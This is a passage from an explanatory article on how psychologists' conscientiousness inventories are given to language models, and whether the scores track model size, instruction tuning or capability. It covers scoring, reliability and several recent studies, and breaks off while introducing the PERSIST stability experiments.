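# Conscientiousness in language models: what personality tests measure, and whether it follows size or ability

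## What conscientiousness is, how it is scored, and how it relates to ability in people

Conscientiousness is the tendency to be careful, dependable, organised and persistent. It is one of the Big Five traits, the standard description of human personality. The other four are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and consideration for others) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Psychologists usually measure all five with an inventory, a questionnaire in which people rate how well short statements, called items, describe them. In the 2020s researchers began to give the same inventories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More recently, some have looked for similar traits in how the models carry out tasks.

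In people, conscientiousness is almost unrelated to intelligence, so an employer learns almost nothing from someone's intelligence about whether they check their work or meet deadlines. The same may not be true of language models. Training might produce care and ability together, or ability alone, and which of these happens affects how far users can trust a more capable model with unsupervised work.

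### The trait and its parts

Psychologists divide each Big Five trait into narrower facets. The NEO inventories of Paul Costa and Robert McCrae have six for conscientiousness: competence (a sense of being able to handle things), order (tidiness and method), dutifulness (keeping to obligations), achievement striving (working towards high goals), self-discipline (getting started and finishing) and deliberation (thinking before acting). In *Personality and Intelligence*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) found an average correlation of .51 between these facets. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, so people who score high on one facet tend to score high on the others, but many are tidy without being ambitious, or the reverse.

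For judging a language model, the useful distinction is between care and achievement. Order, dutifulness and deliberation concern care, competence and achievement striving concern getting results, and self-discipline involves both. The psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones make a related distinction in their book *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), dividing conscientiousness into industriousness (being hard-working, resourceful and competent) and orderliness (being precise, neat and perfectionistic).

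A single conscientiousness score adds together persistence and deliberation, which affect results on tests of ability very differently. A model that retries a failing program forty times until it runs is showing persistence, which directly raises the number of tasks it solves. A model that checks whether a command will delete a user's files before running it is showing deliberation, which many tests of ability would not measure at all.

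### Two inventories and a worked score

Researchers who test models rely mostly on two inventories. One is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which Oliver John and colleagues wrote in 1991. Each of its 44 items completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and respondents answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Nine items concern conscientiousness.

The IPIP-NEO is much longer. Its 300 items come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection, and cover the same facets as the NEO inventories. Sixty measure conscientiousness, ten for each facet, though some of the facets have different names (self-efficacy instead of competence, cautiousness instead of deliberation). The BFI normally gives one score for the whole trait, whereas the IPIP-NEO also gives one for each facet, so it is better for distinguishing care from ambition. It is not quite interchangeable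 with the official NEO. Although their scores correlate highly, Anglim and colleagues excluded IPIP versions from their meta-analysis, partly because the items have substantially different wording.

Scoring is simple arithmetic with one complication. Four of the nine BFI items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. For these the scorer replaces an answer *x* with 6 − *x*, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then takes the mean of all nine values. Here is an imagined respondent:

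| BFI item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a thorough job | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Can be somewhat careless | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Is a reliable worker | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be disorganized | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| Tends to be lazy | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Perseveres until the task is finished | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Does things efficiently | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Makes plans and follows through with them | forward | 3 | 3 |
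| Is easily distracted | reverse | 4 | 2 |

The scored values add up to 33, and 33 / 9 = 3.67, somewhat above the midpoint of 3. A scorer who forgot the reversal would get 31 / 9 = 3.44. The reverse-keyed items also give some protection against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. A respondent who answered 5 to everything would score 29 / 9 = 3.22 rather than 5. The reversed items don't protect against social desirability bias, the habit of choosing whatever answer looks good, because anyone can see that denying carelessness looks better than admitting it.

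### Reliability, validity and factor analysis

A mean of nine answers is worth little if the answers have nothing to do with one another. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across items, repetitions or wordings, and the usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σ*ᵢ*² is the variance of item *i* across respondents (how much their answers to it differ), and σ*ₓ*² is the variance of their total scores. When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. When respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1. For nine items, each with a variance of 1 and an average correlation of .30 with the others, the total has a variance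 of 9 + 72 × .30 = 30.6, and alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 9/30.6), or about .79. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so sixty items with an average correlation of only .15 would reach .91. Anglim and colleagues, who took their reliabilities mostly from test manuals and related materials, report averages of .85 for broad traits and .77 for facets.

Every variance in the formula is calculated across respondents, so there is no variance to measure when one language model answers once. Researchers must instead compute alpha over many models, or over many runs or prompts of one model, and there is no reason to expect both approaches to give the same value.

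A high alpha does not show that the items measure conscientiousness. A respondent's nine answers could be consistent because he flatters himself on all of them. A test is valid if it measures the trait it is named after, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of this. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, so people with high BFI conscientiousness should also score high on the IPIP-NEO version. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits do not agree too closely. If conscientiousness and agreeableness scores rise and fall in step, both probably reflect something more general.

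A questionnaire score has criterion validity if it predicts something outside the questionnaire. For people, a standard criterion is school and university results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance* (Poropat, 2009) pooled samples of over 70,000 students for some comparisons and found that conscientiousness correlated with academic performance. In studies that also measured intelligence, the correlation was largely independent of it.

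The Big Five came from factor analysis, a method of looking for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations between all the items. If people who call themselves thorough also tend to deny being lazy or disorganised, while their answers about parties and small talk vary independently, the first group of items will fall on one factor and the second on another. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the two are related. In human samples, the 44 BFI items generally form the five expected groups. A language model's answers may not, and if they don't, the mean of the nine conscientiousness items has no clear meaning.

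### Conscientiousness and intelligence in people

Phillip Ackerman and Eric Heggestad published the first large meta-analysis of personality and ability in 1997. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* (Ackerman, 2018) reports that they gathered 2,033 correlations from 135 studies of adolescents and adults, and that the average correlation between a trait and an ability rarely exceeded .20. They had little evidence on conscientiousness. Anglim and colleagues point out that the 1997 estimate of its correlation with general intelligence came from between three and six studies.

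Large meta-analyses now show almost no correlation between conscientiousness and general intelligence in people. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of −.02 from 214 studies with 120,885 people. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, found .01 from 369 effect sizes and 345,165 people. The second figure is corrected for unreliability by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The same correction, with the average reliabilities that Anglim and colleagues used, changes their figure only from −.02 to −.023. On either estimate, differences in intelligence account for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences in conscientiousness. The results vary somewhat between populations but stay close to zero, with Stanek and Ones estimating that 80% of true correlations lie between −.11 and .13.

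An average over a broad trait can hide facets that correlate with ability in opposite directions, and the results for individual facets are less clear. One reason is Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students, which supplies about 354,500 of the people in several of the facet estimates and so far outweighs every other study. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) repeats the analysis without it. The table gives both sets of correlations with general mental ability, corrected for unreliability.

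| Trait | All samples | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness overall | .01 | .01 |
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 |
| Orderliness | −.06 | −.06 |
| Achievement | .04 | .04 |
| Persistence | .04 | .04 |
| Dependability | .16 | .16 |
| Order | .17 | −.03 |
| Cautiousness | −.08 | .03 |
| Procrastination avoidance | −.05 | −.05 |

The overall figure does not change because Project Talent contributed no overall conscientiousness score. The relation between industriousness and ability shrinks by more than half, to a value based on 29,414 people, and the relations for order and cautiousness change sign. Only industriousness and dependability still have relations with ability that differ from zero, and both are modest and positive.

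Even these two positive relations may partly reflect how Stanek and Ones sorted their scales. They assigned scales from many inventories to their own categories, whereas Anglim and colleagues analysed four families of inventory separately to avoid mixing scales that share a label but differ in content. The positive relations mostly disappear in these separate analyses. One inventory's industriousness scale correlated at −.06 with intelligence (ten studies, 3,044 people). Dutifulness, the NEO facet closest to dependability, correlated at −.01 (30 studies, 32,006 people), and all six NEO conscientiousness facets fell between −.04 and .05. On some tests, the hard-working part of conscientiousness may rise slightly with people's intelligence, but the evidence is too mixed to say that it does in general.

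Tidiness is the part of conscientiousness most likely to correlate negatively with intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found correlations of −.04 for order on the NEO and −.07 on the organisation scales of two other inventories, and items about cleaning and keeping things tidy were among the stronger negative correlates. Stanek and Ones report a much stronger correlation of −.32 between order and fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from 43,299 people. They also report −.14 between overall conscientiousness and fluid ability, where Anglim and colleagues found almost no correlation (−.01, from 62 studies). *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), a separate meta-analysis, tested six facets and found statistically significant results only for order and achievement striving.

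The relation is weak even though both qualities help people at school and at work. Ackerman points to a possible reason in how psychologists measure them. Personality inventories ask about typical behaviour, what people usually do when they are under little pressure, while intelligence tests measure maximal performance, under time limits and with every reason to try hard, which leaves little room for a person's habits to show. Anglim and colleagues and *Of Anchors & Sails* also discuss a compensation hypothesis, in which less able people may rely on effort and routine to keep up, while very able people may not need to. This would lower the correlation, whereas persistent study builds knowledge and so should raise it. The two processes could be cancelling each other out, and pooled correlations cannot show whether they are.

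Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of real and simulated job selection, where applicants have a motive to impress. In that setting, the correlation between conscientiousness and intelligence rose to .07. Intelligent applicants may be better at spotting the answer the employer wants, and a capable language model could be too.

### What the same result would look like in models

To show the same result in language models, researchers would need to give many models one score for conscientiousness and one for capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks that have a right answer or a success criterion. The two scores would have to be nearly uncorrelated. A pattern like this, in which two qualities vary separately, is called a dissociation.

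A correlation near zero can result from testing too few models or from using unreliable scores. With 12 models, a correlation of 0 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.57 to .57. With 50 models, the interval is −.28 to .28. These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from one company share training data and methods, so 50 models provide less information than 50 unrelated people would. Unreliable scores also pull correlations towards zero. If a questionnaire had a reliability of only .25 when given to models, a true correlation of .50 with capability would appear as .25, even if capability were measured perfectly. An absence of correlation therefore counts as a dissociation only once the conscientiousness score has been shown to be reliable and valid for models, which its record with people does not establish.

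Many experiments on models measure variation within one model. A researcher changes the model's prompt, often with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer or act as a described kind of person), and records how the scores change. The results have no direct bearing on whether more capable models are more conscientious, because a relation within individuals can differ from the relation between individuals and even have the opposite sign. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, telling a model to be careful might improve its accuracy even if careful models are in general no more accurate than careless ones. The human meta-analyses compare people with each other, so only a comparison between models is parallel to them.

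A model's size is also distinct from its capability. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Researchers like to use it because developers of openly released models publish it, though many commercial developers keep theirs secret. Within a family of models built the same way, the larger ones are usually more capable. Across families and years the link is much looser, and a small recent model can outperform a much larger old one. If conscientiousness scores rise from the small to the large members of a family, that is evidence about size among models built that way, and researchers would have to measure capability to learn whether the scores follow it too.

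The last complication is that models differ in how they were trained. A base model is trained only to predict text. If a researcher gives it a questionnaire, it continues the document, and its answers reflect what a plausible author might have written. An instruction-tuned model is trained further, on example conversations and judgements of which replies are better, to follow instructions and act as an assistant. It answers as that assistant, a character that developers want to be helpful and dependable. This further training probably raises both the model's conscientiousness score on questionnaires and its success at tasks that depend on following instructions. In a sample that mixes base and instruction-tuned models, the two scores could therefore correlate strongly even if they were unrelated within each kind.

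## Questionnaire scores and how they change with model size

Researchers who give a personality inventory to a language model have to make choices that do not come up with human respondents, such as whether the model can see its earlier answers and which character it answers as. These choices affect the scores and differ between studies. If one study finds a mean conscientiousness score of 4.5 and another finds 4.2, the difference may come from the methods rather than the models.

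### How a model fills in an inventory

A researcher can start a fresh conversation for every item or put many items in the same one. With fresh conversations, the IPIP-NEO takes 300 separate prompts, and no answer can influence another. In a shared conversation, the model can see its earlier answers, as a person filling in a paper form can, and may adjust later answers to match. The items could then seem to measure a single trait only because the model is matching its earlier answers.

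*Personality at Scale*, a 2024 workshop paper by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, compared several ways of presenting the BFI. The researchers gave models the items in batches of 11 or one at a time, with or without the earlier conversation, and ran each test 100 times, reordering the items each time. With batches, keeping the earlier conversation made scores vary more from run to run, which the researchers had not expected. With single items, keeping it made small models' scores very erratic but made scores vary less in models above about 70 billion parameters. A much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025), examines how reordering and rewording the items affect the scores of 25 open models.

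Researchers also differ in how they read the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so after an item such as "Is a reliable worker" it has a probability for each number from 1 to 5. Some researchers let the model write its answer, which in effect draws a number at random according to these probabilities. Others read the probabilities directly and record the most likely number. Suppose the probabilities are .55 for 5, .40 for 4 and .05 for 3. Recording the most likely number gives a score of 5 every time, whereas the average of many sampled answers is 5 × .55 + 4 × .40 + 3 × .05 = 4.50. Reading the probabilities also works with base models, which might continue the prompt with something other than a number. However, developers of commercial chatbots often do not reveal the probabilities.

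Sampled answers also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random they are. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperatures close to 0, it almost always picks the most likely option. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities in the example become .46, .40 and .14, and the average falls from 4.50 to 4.32. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI, at several temperatures. They single out neuroticism and extraversion as sensitive to temperature, so conscientiousness scores may be fairly robust to this setting.

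The questionnaire items may not suit a language model. An item about tidying a room has no obvious meaning for a model, which has no room, so its rating is either a guess or a description of an imagined person. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning how well their items cover the trait when the respondent is a language model. The original items did not meet an adequate standard, but versions adapted for language models could. Most of the studies in this section used the original items.

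The meaning of a score depends most on who the model is told to answer as. If the prompt contains only the questionnaire, or adds "You are a helpful assistant", an instruction-tuned model answers as its usual assistant character. If it gets a persona prompt, it answers as the person described. Scores for the assistant character might reveal something about the model as people normally use it, while persona scores show how the model portrays someone else. Researchers and journalists often call both the model's personality.

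### Typical scores

Chatbots usually rate themselves as more conscientious than people rate themselves. In a *Scientific Reports* study, Sophie Körner, a psychologist at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, and her colleagues gave standard questionnaires to seven chatbots and 70 people. On average, the chatbots rated themselves more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than the people rated themselves, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). The chatbots also wrote short self-descriptions in German, and human judges could recognise conscientiousness in them.

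The seven models ranged from small open ones, such as Phi-3 and Orca-2, to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* reports that each model took the tests ten times. Seventy questionnaires from seven models are much weaker evidence than 70 from different people, because most of the variation comes from repeating the test on the same systems. The study is good evidence that these seven chatbots described themselves favourably, but it cannot precisely estimate the gap between chatbots in general and people.

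Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China found a similar pattern with the BFI-2, in a study that Digital Trends covered. They gave the questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and also tested Le Chat in French. The chatbots' answers generally emphasized dependability and cooperativeness and indicated very little negative emotion. Gemini's conscientiousness scores were higher in Mandarin than in English. The researchers could not tell whether such shifts came from the language, the training data or how the models interpreted the translated statements. No chatbot's answers fully matched survey results from people in the corresponding country.

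An earlier study at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia also found elevated conscientiousness, which Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* lists among the traits on which repeated tests agreed fairly well. Many models from different companies give favourable answers, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one product. Instruction tuning would be expected to produce such answers whether or not the models do careful work, because most users would think an assistant that called itself lazy was faulty. The favourable answers may therefore be partly social desirability bias, which a questionnaire cannot distinguish from actual conscientiousness without a check on behaviour.

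### Eighteen models answering as 1,250 people

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tests whether questionnaire scores from language models meet the standards that psychologists apply to people. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, the University of Cambridge and other universities, later extended this preprint to newer models. It covers 18 models from five families: PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, which also covers 18 models and reaches the same main conclusions. The figures below are from the preprint.

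Reliability and validity statistics require responses that vary, so the researchers varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues. In one description, the speaker likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined each description with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, for example with numbers or with letters. They treated each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) as a respondent.

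Each simulated respondent answered 419 items: the 300 in the IPIP-NEO, the 44 in the BFI and 75 from 11 other psychological scales. Each model therefore gave 523,750 answers. The researchers presented each item separately, so no answer could affect another, and read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options. They used the same 1,250 combinations for every test, so they could match each respondent's scores across tests and calculate the correlations.

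The table gives three results for each model. The first is Cronbach's alpha for the 60 conscientiousness items of the IPIP-NEO. The second is convergent validity, the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, across all five traits. The third is that average minus the average correlation between scores for different traits. The researchers required a difference of at least .40 as evidence of discriminant validity.

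| Model | Training | Alpha, conscientiousness | Same-trait correlation | Gap over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −.55 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | instruction-tuned | .92 | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | instruction-tuned | .96 | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | .98 | .90 | .51 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | instruction-tuned | .96 | .87 | .48 |
| Llama 2 7B | base | .05 | −.01 | −.03 |
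| Llama 2 13B | base | .07 | −.01 | −.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | .07 | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | .84 | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | instruction-tuned | .93 | .82 | .29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | instruction-tuned | .93 | .80 | .42 |
| Mistral 7B | base | .10 | .03 | −.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | .53 | .28 | .09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | base | .12 | .04 | .01 |
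| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | .93 | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o mini | instruction-tuned | .93 | .81 | .43 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | .97 | .90 | .48 |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Another table in the preprint gives slightly different values for two models. It lists .82 and .39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, and a gap of .38 for GPT-4o mini. With those values, neither model would reach the .40 threshold.

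Instruction tuning has by far the largest effect. None of the six base models answered consistently from item to item, and their two conscientiousness scores were almost uncorrelated. Increasing the base model's size from Llama 2 7B to 70B did not help. Among the instruction-tuned models, both consistency and the correlation between the two scores generally improved with size, although the improvement from Flan-PaLM 62B to 540B was small.

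The largest Flan-PaLM model's answers were much more uniform than the smallest one's, although their alphas are almost the same, because alpha changes little near the top of its range. For a scale of 60 items with equal variances, an alpha of .92 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about .16, .96 to about .29, and .98 to about .45. The largest model's answers were also more uniform than people's usually are, given that Anglim and colleagues report an average reliability of .85 for broad traits, mostly from shorter scales.

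PaLM 62B's alpha of −.55 means that its item scores correlated negatively on average, even after the scorer reversed the reverse-keyed items. This would happen if the model chose its answers by the format of the prompt and largely ignored the items. If a change of format moved every answer from 2 to 4, scores on forward items would rise and scores on reversed items would fall. On the BFI, a respondent who gave the same answer to all nine conscientiousness items would score between 2.78 and 3.22. PaLM 62B's BFI scores fit this explanation, since at least the middle half of its 1,250 scores on each trait were identical.

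The researchers used the 11 additional scales as outside criteria. The three relevant to conscientiousness measure how much a respondent values achievement, conformity and security, which conscientious people tend to value more. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with these values at .74, .73 and .59, respectively. All the instruction-tuned PaLM models did better on this test than the base model, and the researchers found the same difference in the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families.

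Agreement with these criteria rose consistently with size for extraversion and neuroticism, but not for conscientiousness. Llama 2-Chat 7B's conscientiousness score correlated more strongly with achievement (.51) than the scores of the 13B and 70B versions did. GPT-4o mini did slightly better than GPT-4o on achievement and security. Such exceptions matter because achievement is close to the ambitious part of the trait, while conformity and security are close to its careful part. Flan-PaLM 540B's score was about equally related to achievement and conformity, so a high score from that model did not indicate one part more than the other.

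These criteria lie outside the inventory, but they are still questionnaires that the model answered under the same prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that this similarity in method could explain the correlations, so they added a test with free text. Their prompts set a trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, using 104 adjectives such as "lazy" and "hardworking". Four models wrote social media updates under these prompts, and separate software estimated personality from the text. The prompted level of conscientiousness correlated with the software's estimate at .68 in Flan-PaLM 540B, .72 in Llama 2-Chat 70B, .77 in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and .81 in GPT-4o. Across all five traits and four models, inventory scores correlated with the estimates at an average of .67, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

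### Consistent role-play

In a study of people, high reliability means that a test can tell respondents apart. Here, the 1,250 respondents behind each figure are all the same model answering under different prompts. An alpha of .98 for Flan-PaLM 540B means that prompts that make the model rate itself as more thorough usually also make it rate itself as less lazy. The model can consistently portray a careful person or a careless one, but this doesn't show that the model itself works carefully.

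The writing experiment is evidence of the same skill. When a prompt describes the writer as extremely lazy, the model scores lower on the questionnaire and writes posts that sound like someone who avoids responsibility. Both results follow from the instruction, so the correlation between them would be high in any model that followed it well. Participants in the earlier research had no such instruction, which may explain why their correlation was lower.

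If a model's character never changed and it gave the same answers to all 1,250 prompts, its scores would have no variance, and neither alpha nor a correlation could be calculated. Flan-PaLMChilla 62B gave one conscientiousness item the same rating under every prompt, so the researchers had to drop the item before computing alpha, even though it might have been the scale's best evidence of a stable character.

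Some of the consistency might come from how the answer scale is presented rather than from role-play. Suppose one format leads a model to use the extremes, so that it rates itself 5 for thoroughness and 1 for laziness, and another leads it to answer 4 and 2. Once the laziness item is reverse-scored, every item scores 5 in the first format and 4 in the second. The items would be perfectly consistent, even though the model had described an equally favourable character both times. The same effect would create correlations between different desirable traits. Such correlations remained substantial in the best models, averaging .39 in Flan-PaLM 540B and .42 in GPT-4o. Comparing the variation across the 50 descriptions with the variation across the 25 formats would show how much came from each.

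The simulated sample also contains at most 50 different people, because the 1,250 answers to each item come from 50 descriptions used 25 times each. Serapio-García and colleagues raise this point about factor analysis, which they carried out only "with great caution". In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items fell on the factor they belong to in people, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

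The results still show that larger instruction-tuned models are better at identifying which statements belong together and at staying consistent with a described character while rating them. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that this depends on the same abilities as following instructions and understanding language, since reliability and validity improved along with the models' results on reading comprehension and reasoning tests. Measurement quality therefore seems to follow capability. A comparison of two models with 62 billion parameters gives some support for this. Flan-PaLMChilla, which was trained on more text for its size than Flan-PaLM, had a gap of .48 between same-trait and different-trait correlations. Flan-PaLM's gap was .41, and that of a model almost nine times larger was .51.

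### Scores by size

A model can answer more consistently without rating itself any higher, so the rise in reliability leaves open whether conscientiousness scores go up with size. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the median scores of larger and smaller instruction-tuned models in four families:

| Comparison | Change in median conscientiousness with size |
|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B, 62B, 540B | higher on both inventories |
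| Mistral 7B Instruct to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | higher |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | higher |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B, 70B | no consistent rise |

Flan-PaLM's median BFI scores rose with model size for all four socially desirable traits, including conscientiousness, and fell for neuroticism. Agreeableness, for example, went from 3.33 to 3.67 and then 3.89. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. Because conscientiousness rose on both inventories, its increase is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of the BFI.

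Even so, these comparisons are weak evidence of a general trend. Two of them involve only two models each, and if size had no effect, the larger model would still score higher about half the time. Three models' scores would still rise with size one time in six. Mixtral also differs from Mistral in design, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text (12.9 billion, compared with Mistral's 7 billion). OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. All the medians come from models answering as the 50 described people, so a rise might mean that larger models portray ordinary people as more conscientious, and we would learn little about the models' own habits.

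Tosato and colleagues come closer to measuring the models' usual character. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models from three families: five Llama models (1 to 405 billion parameters), three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion) and five Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 72 billion). For their main comparison by size, they used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and set the temperature to 0, so that little besides the order of the items would change the answers. In all three families, larger models described themselves more favourably. The effect was clearest for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where larger models had higher average scores that varied less between runs.

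This is the best evidence that questionnaire conscientiousness rises with size. It comes from more models than the earlier comparisons, and instruction tuning cannot explain it, because no base models took part. But most models with fewer than five billion parameters often gave unusable answers, which the researchers had to leave blank. For the smallest Gemma model, they replaced "N/A" with 2.5, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3. If larger models normally score well above the midpoint, counting non-answers as nearly neutral makes the smallest one look less conscientious. The Llama series also mixes two releases, with the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.2 and the larger ones from Llama 3.1.

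Careless answering could make scores rise with model size even when every answer is valid. A model that picks numbers at random will average 3 on any trait. If a small model would rate itself 4.5 but answers 30% of the items at random, its expected score is .7 × 4.5 + .3 × 3 = 4.05. A larger model that would also rate itself 4.5, but answers only 10% at random, would score 4.35. Measured conscientiousness would then rise with size only because the larger model understood more of the questions. Since reliability did improve with size in most of the instruction-tuned models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, this probably accounts for some of the trend. It cannot explain an increase between two models that both answer reliably. Comparing the two larger Flan-PaLM models, which had alphas of .96 and .98, would therefore be a fairer test than any comparison with a model of one or two billion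 parameters.

Differences between models may be small. Zierahn and colleagues gave the inventory with the best content validity to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Size is one of the ways models differ, so it cannot account for more than that. Averaging many answers from each model might still reveal a small effect of size, but it would be of little use for predicting how a particular model will answer. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found statistically significant differences between their six models on four of the five traits. The two results are compatible, because a test repeated many times can detect a difference too small to matter.

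Tosato and colleagues asked models to answer as a teacher, a Buddhist monk and people with various psychiatric conditions. In their statistical analysis, the combination of persona and trait had a far larger effect than the model family. Serapio-García and colleagues measured how far prompts could move a score on a five-point scale, where the largest possible change is 4 points. Averaged over the five traits, the change was 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. A few adjectives in the prompt can therefore change a large model's score by several times the increase in agreeableness from Flan-PaLM 8B to 540B.

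### Instruction tuning and the top of the scale

Instruction tuning raises conscientiousness scores and makes them more reliable. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than their base versions on conscientiousness and the other desirable traits, and lower on neuroticism. Zierahn and colleagues found the same shift when they compared base and tuned versions in their much larger sample of models. The base and tuned versions of a model have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

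A base model with an alpha of .07 has no measurable level of conscientiousness, so the comparison does not show that tuning turns a careless model into a careful one. If the base model's answers are close to random, its score will be near 3, and any consistently favourable set of answers will score higher. Developers may also tune the small and large models in a family differently, so even a study with only instruction-tuned models does not completely isolate the effect of size. That would require models of several sizes tuned with the same data and method.

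Scores close to the maximum also leave little room to measure improvement. In the bilingual study, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. The BFI-2 has 12 items for each trait, so an average of 4.81 corresponds to a total of almost 58 out of 60. The difference of 0.07 between ChatGPT-4o's two scores amounts to less than one point on one item. If a model's conscientiousness score is equally high, a later version can score only a fraction of a point higher, however much more careful it has become.

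The same limit makes high scores look stable, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary between runs. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores with an average of *m* cannot have a variance above (5 − *m*)(*m* − 1). The standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) can therefore be as high as 2 when the average is 3, but only about 0.87 when it is 4.8. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models had higher and more stable conscientiousness scores, but the greater stability may be partly a result of the higher scores.

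A ceiling on scores can also hide a relation between conscientiousness and capability. Suppose 20 recent models differ widely in ability and care but all rate themselves between 4.7 and 5. The small differences between their scores would come largely from item order, temperature and prompt wording, so their correlation with capability would probably be close to zero. Conscientiousness also has a near-zero correlation with intelligence in people, but people's scores are spread across much of the scale, so a ceiling cannot explain the human result.

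## Whether scores stay the same when the test is repeated or reworded

People's Big Five scores usually change little over a few weeks, and psychologists call the agreement between two sittings test-retest reliability. Language models need more checks than a repeated test, because changes in a questionnaire that a person would hardly notice can alter a model's answers.

At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the test reveals little. Researchers instead make changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as shuffling or paraphrasing the items, labeling the options with letters instead of numbers, listing "strongly agree" first, translating the questionnaire, or leaving earlier answers visible. Paraphrasing is also useful because the standard inventories are widely available online, so a model may have been trained on the items. *FATE-5* (2026),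 a paper on controlling models' traits, uses several questionnaires partly for this reason and partly because prompt wording and response format can affect the results.

A change in the test can shift models' scores without changing how the models rank. If listing the options in reverse lowers every model's conscientiousness score by 0.2, the ranking stays the same. If it lowers some scores and raises others, the ranking depends on the arbitrary order of the options. A study of conscientiousness and model size needs a stable ranking, but most studies of consistency measure how much each model's answers vary.

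### The PERSIST experiments

The largest of these studies is PERSIST (Personality Stability in Synthetic Text), by Tommaso Tosato of the Mila institute in Montreal and seven colleagues. For *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, they collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They gave the models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They also rewrote both questionnaires to suit language models, changing "tends to be lazy" to "seems to put in minimal effort" and "is easily distracted" to "can easily drift off-topic".

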